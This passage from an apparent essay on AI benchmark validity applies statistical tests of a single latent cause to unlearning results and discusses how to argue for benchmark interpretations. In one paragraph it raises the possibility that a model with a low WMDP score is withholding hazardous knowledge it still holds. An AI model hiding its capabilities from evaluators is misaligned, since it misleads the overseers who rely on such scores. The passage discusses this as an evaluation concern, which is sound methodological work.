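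VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, turned this reasoning into two formal tests. The first estimates the loadings from the correlations between at least three scores and assumes that the errors are independent. The second needs no loadings and works with two scores, but it requires at least three conditions, such as an original model and two altered versions. It checks whether each change in a score is the product of one number for that score and another for the condition. Both tests assume that the scores vary linearly with the attribute and that the data come from independent subjects.

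VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the tests to a five-item questionnaire on life satisfaction. They compared people who died within four years with people who survived, because the ratio should hold for any variable related to the answers only through the attribute. In an earlier analysis, higher agreement with four of the items was associated with a 15% to 28% lower risk of death. The fifth item, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing," had almost no association with it. With data on 12,135 people, both tests rejected a single underlying cause (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹ for the first). The questionnaire had passed the usual checks based on factor analysis. They still consider it useful, but not as a measure of one attribute with uniform effects.

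Ye, Zhang and Wu's unlearning experiment can be used for a rough version of the second test because they measured knowledge of the same famous people in four ways. The table shows the drop in score on each kind of question divided by the drop on plain questions.

| Training | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 1.17 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
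| NPO | 1 | 1.13 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Refusal training | 1 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Preference for refusals | 1 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

If all four methods had acted only through one attribute, the rows would match apart from noise. The rows for gradient ascent and NPO nearly match, but both kinds of refusal training produced a clearly different pattern. The score changes must therefore have at least two causes, and the obvious candidates are knowledge and willingness to answer. This doesn't show that knowledge itself is several things, because refusal training probably didn't change knowledge.

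The match between gradient ascent and NPO is only weak evidence of a single cause. The two methods are similar, and if both damage knowledge and reading ability in the same proportion, the scores will keep a constant ratio even though two attributes have changed. Increasing the dose of one method has the same weakness. Agreement between very different interventions, such as filtering the training data and removing a module, would be stronger evidence. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt say that passing the test doesn't prove there is one cause, but that passing it with many treatments and outcomes would be a reason to believe there is.

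Language models also fit the assumptions poorly. Accuracy can't respond linearly near the guessing rate, so it is safer to make small changes to models that start well above it. Given what Kearns found, loadings taken from a leaderboard may mostly show how each score rises with model size, which is a reason to prefer the second test. Copies of one model are not independent subjects unless researchers alter each one separately, with different random seeds.

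### Using the experiments without the claim of existence

A nomological theorist can use the same experiments without claiming that the attribute exists. Freiesleben recommends drawing up the nomological network, which sets out how the attribute should relate to other attributes and to test scores, before building a benchmark. For reasoning, the network might start from a leading theory of human abilities, which links reasoning to working memory and to narrower tasks such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Researchers then check whether scores across many models correlate as the network predicts. With an experiment, they can also test a stricter prediction, such as how far a biology score should fall after a model unlearns virology.

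If the prediction fails, either the benchmark or the network may be at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. If the prediction succeeds, the result supports the network, whether or not there is a single underlying cause. Freiesleben accepts that a real causal structure would also make the prediction succeed, so a realist needs this result too, but it is only part of the realist's case.

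Argument-based theorists treat the experiments as tests of the assumptions behind an interpretation. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) describe four steps: state the intended conclusion, list the conditions it requires, gather evidence for and against them, and narrow the conclusion to fit. Suppose a developer concludes from a low WMDP score that a model lacks hazardous knowledge. One condition is that the model isn't withholding what it knows. If retraining on other facts restores the score, the developer can conclude only that the model doesn't give the answers when asked directly. Freiesleben and Zezulka see this approach as compatible with realism, which concerns what validity is rather than how to argue for it.

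Eronen points out that a score can help predict something without causing it, as a barometer reading helps predict a storm. But if the two are correlated only because of a common cause, the correlation can fail when something else changes one of them. For example, a reasoning score that predicts how well models do at office work may stop doing so once a developer fine-tunes a model on the benchmark's type of task. Someone who gives up the causal claim and relies on the correlation alone would have to check it again after each such change.
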